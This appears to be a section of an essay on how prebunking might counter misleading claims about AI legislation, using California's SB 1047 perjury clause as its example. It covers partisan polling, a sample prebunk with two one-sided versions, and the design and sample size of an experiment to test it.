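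Presumably, far fewer people could describe a clause in an AI bill. Their unfamiliarity with the bill favours inoculation, because the "playbook" briefing by Guo and colleagues helped people only with unfamiliar claims, and the warning by Bolsen and Druckman protected opinions about a technology hardly anyone knew. Errors in a prebunk are also more serious, since it may be the first thing many readers learn about a bill.

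A prebunk can rely on expert agreement only for some claims. Lawyers from opposing camps can usually agree on what a clause requires, although some clauses are unclear. Expert opinion on the danger from advanced AI has no equivalent of the 97 per cent consensus figure on climate change. In one paper, Trippenbach and colleagues write that leading experts support the case for existential risk, and also cite research in which experts consider catastrophic risks unlikely. Both statements can be true, because a risk can be unlikely and still worth preventing. A prebunk that quoted only one of them would misrepresent expert opinion.

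Party alignment is more favourable on AI policy than on climate change. Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, according to surveys including Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll of 2,980 people reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026).

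| Survey | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026 | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 72% (includes others) | 68% |

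Neither party has a settled advantage with voters on AI yet. In mid-September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

Signs of a partisan divide are growing, though. In the Annenberg survey, 73 per cent of Democrats said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues surveyed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats have since become more hostile to them and Republicans more favourable. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to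 coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. The conditions for a prebunk are therefore fairly good now but may get worse.

The speed of change counts strongly against prebunks about what AI can do. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on mainly software-related tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, the horizon after t months will be

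h(t) = 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

Suppose a prebunk published that month said that it was an exaggeration to claim AI can do a programmer's 40-hour week of work. If this trend held, the horizon would pass 40 hours about two months later and reach about 86 hours after six months. People who remembered the prebunk would then dismiss a claim that had become true.

Specialists misjudge AI progress too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon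 trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that alternative analyses changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, whereas one kind of systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Bills also change quickly, but each version has a date and a public text. A communicator can name the version a prebunk addresses and replace the prebunk when legislators amend the bill. Election experiments by Linegar and colleagues suggest that a language model could help with the rewriting, but someone would need to check the result against the current clause.

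The most serious difficulty is that AI policy has interested parties on several sides. The climate prebunks answered a petition from one side of an argument about science. On AI, companies, investors and safety groups all pay to influence opinion, and each of them could prebunk the others' accurate claims. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public for stricter rules, and mention the industry's super PACs among the obstacles they face. Any of these groups could use research on persuasion. When Guo and colleagues gave a language model their findings on persuasion strategies, simulated readers found its false claims slightly more believable, at 2.94 out of 7 compared with 2.68.

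This rivalry helps an honest communicator in one way: informed people on each side will look for mistakes in a draft. They are most likely to agree on a text if it covers only the wording of one version of one bill.

### A model prebunk

The claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software is a suitable example, because it contains some truth and the relevant clause is public. A prebunk about California's SB 1047 could have read like this in late June 2024:

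> As of late June 2024, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would not send developers to jail just because criminals misuse their software, though you may hear that it would. Companies that train the very largest AI models would have to certify "under penalty of perjury" that they have followed the bill's safety requirements. In California, perjury means stating something you know to be false, so a developer who tests a model honestly and fails to foresee a crime has not committed perjury. The claim is partly true, because a developer who lied in the certificate could go to prison. Some critics also worry that a prosecutor might treat an honest mistake as a lie. The warning "Lie to the state about your AI model and you could go to prison" is alarming but accurate, so a message's being alarming doesn't make it false. To judge a claim that a law would send people to jail, you need to know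 what they would have to do first. The bill's current text is on the Legislature's website.

The warning is only the words "You may hear that", with no accusation against anyone. A warning about politically motivated groups had no detectable benefit in the American election experiment, and a reader who opposes AI regulation could easily feel insulted by one.

The prebunk states the misleading claim once, in a plain sentence, so that readers can recognise it later without first hearing the best case for it. It covers no other claim about the bill, which keeps it focused on the attack it is meant to answer.

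Most of the text is about the perjury clause, since facts seem to account for much of a prebunk's effect. Quoting the clause also lets readers check the refutation. A published version should add the section number.

A seat-belt prebunk should include the fact that some people have died in burning cars. For the same reason, this prebunk includes the fact that liars could go to prison. No experiment has compared prebunks with and without such a concession, so this choice rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

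The reminder about alarming messages comes from the briefing by Guo and colleagues. The reminder may be unnecessary, but it takes only one sentence, and readers can then apply it to the accurate message about prison. Examples of sound messages helped players of the WhatsApp game in Jordan, but those players also practised and got feedback. Reading one example may help much less.

The prebunk advises readers to check what someone would have to do before going to jail, and they can ask the same question about other bills. Nobody has tested whether readers given a question like this would do so. The prebunk includes a date because it went out of date within about two months, when the August amendments removed the perjury clause.

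### The same subject from one side

A group campaigning for the bill might have written this instead:

> Big Tech lobbyists are trying to scare you about SB 1047. They say it would put developers in jail for other people's crimes. That is false. The bill only asks the richest AI companies to take sensible precautions.

The refutation is correct, but a reader would probably conclude that nobody could go to prison under the bill. Writers would also be tempted to use the warning because their audience is ready to believe it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71 per cent of Americans do not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when they develop data centres. A message that relies on this distrust could make people reject the companies' accurate objections along with the false one.

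A group campaigning against the bill might have written:

> Activists will tell you honest developers have nothing to fear from SB 1047. But developers would have to sign a statement under penalty of perjury, and people go to prison for perjury. Would you sign a promise about software that can surprise even its makers?

This text also quotes the clause correctly but leaves out that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so readers would probably conclude that an honest mistake could send a developer to prison.

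Both versions have the form of an inoculation. In each, the writers chose a claim that only the other side makes, told readers to distrust whoever makes it, and left out the fact that would have helped their opponents. This is the main problem, and checking the sentences one by one would not reveal it. The best safeguard is to ask an informed person on each side what the draft leaves out. A fair campaign would also answer claims from both camps, for example by following the prebunk about jail with one about the supporters' assurance that the bill created no licensing regime.

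### How to test it

A test should compare a group that reads the prebunk, a group that reads the same facts about the bill without the warning, the misleading claim or the reminder, and a group that reads something unrelated. The election experiments with AI-written prebunks did not compare them with the facts alone. Komissarov calls for a similar comparison in AI literacy.

Afterwards, participants would see messages from both camps, all about one version of one bill, so that every message could be judged against the same text. The table gives examples for SB 1047 as it stood in June 2024.

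| | Opponents' messages | Supporters' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A developer who lies to the state about a model could go to prison | A start-up that only trains small models would not be covered |
| Half-truth | The bill covers fine-tuning regardless of what it costs | The bill creates no licensing regime |
| False | Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Nobody could go to prison under the bill |

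The last message is meant to identify people who draw too broad a conclusion from the prebunk. Someone who remembers only that "the jail claim is false" will believe the message.

Twelve sound and twelve misleading messages, divided equally between the camps, would make the test more reliable than several earlier experiments, which used only two or three sound items. Some messages should concern the perjury clause, and others should concern parts of the bill that the prebunk does not mention. Lawyers from both camps should agree on the answers before the test. The researchers should drop any message the lawyers disagree about, such as the claim that the shutdown requirement would end open-source AI.

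Participants could rate, from 1 to 7, how accurate an impression of the bill each message gives, because asking whether each message is true would not work for the half-truths. They should also answer a few questions about what they concluded, such as whether a company could release a very large model in 2029 without an outside auditor's approval (under the June text, it could not).

The main result would be discernment, with a second measure showing whether the prebunk favoured one camp:

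discernment = average rating of sound messages − average rating of misleading messages

lean = average rating of supporters' messages − average rating of opponents' messages

Suppose the one-sided text about Big Tech made people rate all the opponents' messages one point lower, whether sound or misleading. The average ratings for sound and misleading messages would each fall by half a point, so discernment would stay the same, but the lean would rise by a full point. In a study that included only the opponents' misleading messages, the one-point drop would have looked like a success.

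The researchers should measure discernment about a month after the reading, because that is closer to how people would use a prebunk in a real campaign. The participants tested then should not take the same test on the first day, since taking it can work as a booster. The researchers could test a separate, smaller group on the first day to measure the immediate effect.

Observing what people do would also be useful. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. Signing is still a poor measure of whether a neutral prebunk works, because neither more nor fewer signatures would show better judgement. Researchers could instead record how many people open a link to the bill before answering.

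Using a bill from 2024 would avoid misleading anyone about legislation that is still being debated. A current bill would be more realistic, but the researchers would have to correct every misleading message at the end, and participants might read about the bill elsewhere during the month.

### How many people the test needs

An effect of d = 0.15 is a reasonable target, because it is what Guo and colleagues estimated for their full briefing. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

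people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With d = 0.15, the experiment needs 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700 people in each group.

Guo and colleagues had only 140 to 155 people in each group. By the same method, an experiment of that size had roughly a 25 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 on average discernment. The lack of a significant average effect is therefore weak evidence that the briefing did not work.

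The number of people needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller.

| Effect on discernment (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.15 | 700 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.075 | 2,790 |

If about half the participants drop out within the month, as in the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, each of the three groups has to start with 1,400 people for about 700 to finish the test, or 4,200 people in total. The researchers would also have to check that the prebunk did not cause particular kinds of people to drop out.

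Even this test could easily miss some of the most interesting differences. If the prebunk's advantage over the plain statement is half its advantage over no message, roughly as in the 2010 meta-analysis, it would be about 0.075, and detecting it would require 2,790 people in each group. The same number would be needed if an initial effect of 0.15 fell by half within the month.

Testing whether the prebunk works better in one party than in the other is just as hard, because detecting a difference of 0.15 between the effects on Democrats and Republicans takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.15. Guo and colleagues found the largest gains among people who lean Republican, but the difference between the parties was not significant. With 700 people per group, researchers could learn whether the prebunk works better than an unrelated text after a month, but they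 should treat all other results as exploratory.

### Who could deliver it

Independent experts look like the best messengers. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose experts outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency, 21 per cent chose AI companies, and 17 per cent trusted none of the options. Trusting a group to explain a bill is slightly different, but the order would probably be similar.

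Independence is hard to establish in a field where companies and campaign groups fund much of the discussion. Trust in scientists would be uneven, since Eom and colleagues found that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A government department would also face distrust. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 59 per cent of Americans distrust the national government on data centres.

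It might be better for a known supporter and a known opponent of the bill to sign the same text. Neither would have to change position, because the prebunk would only describe the clause. The American election experiment offers some support for this, since Republican judges and officials persuaded their own side better than the prebunk did, although most of that effect soon faded. Researchers could also test whether joint signatures would help on AI.

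A prebunk could be aimed at legislators and their staff, local journalists and people who receive a ready-made protest letter, rather than the whole public. These groups are all likely to meet specific claims about a bill, and they have more reason than most people to read five paragraphs about it. Interest among the general public is growing from a low level. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026.

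### What it cannot reach

A prebunk about a clause would not settle disagreements about values. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries. People who fully understand a bill can still disagree about that trade-off, so a campaign should not count either answer as an error.

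A prebunk also can't do much to help people judge forecasts, because nobody can yet look up whether a bill would drive companies out of California or prevent a disaster. It can honestly do no more about the prediction itself than explain what that prediction depends on.

The prebunk would also do little about the advertisements that never mention AI, which the super PACs used heavily in 2026. A voter who sees a candidate praised for standing up to drug companies has no claim about AI to check, and knowing what perjury means will not help them find out who paid for the advertisement or why. A short factual notice could list the groups on both sides, their main backers and the AI laws they want, and state that these groups also advertise on other subjects. It would warn voters about motives, with evidence, but would have no misleading argument to refute. It would depend on sponsors disclosing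 their donors, and it should remind voters that the praise may still be true.
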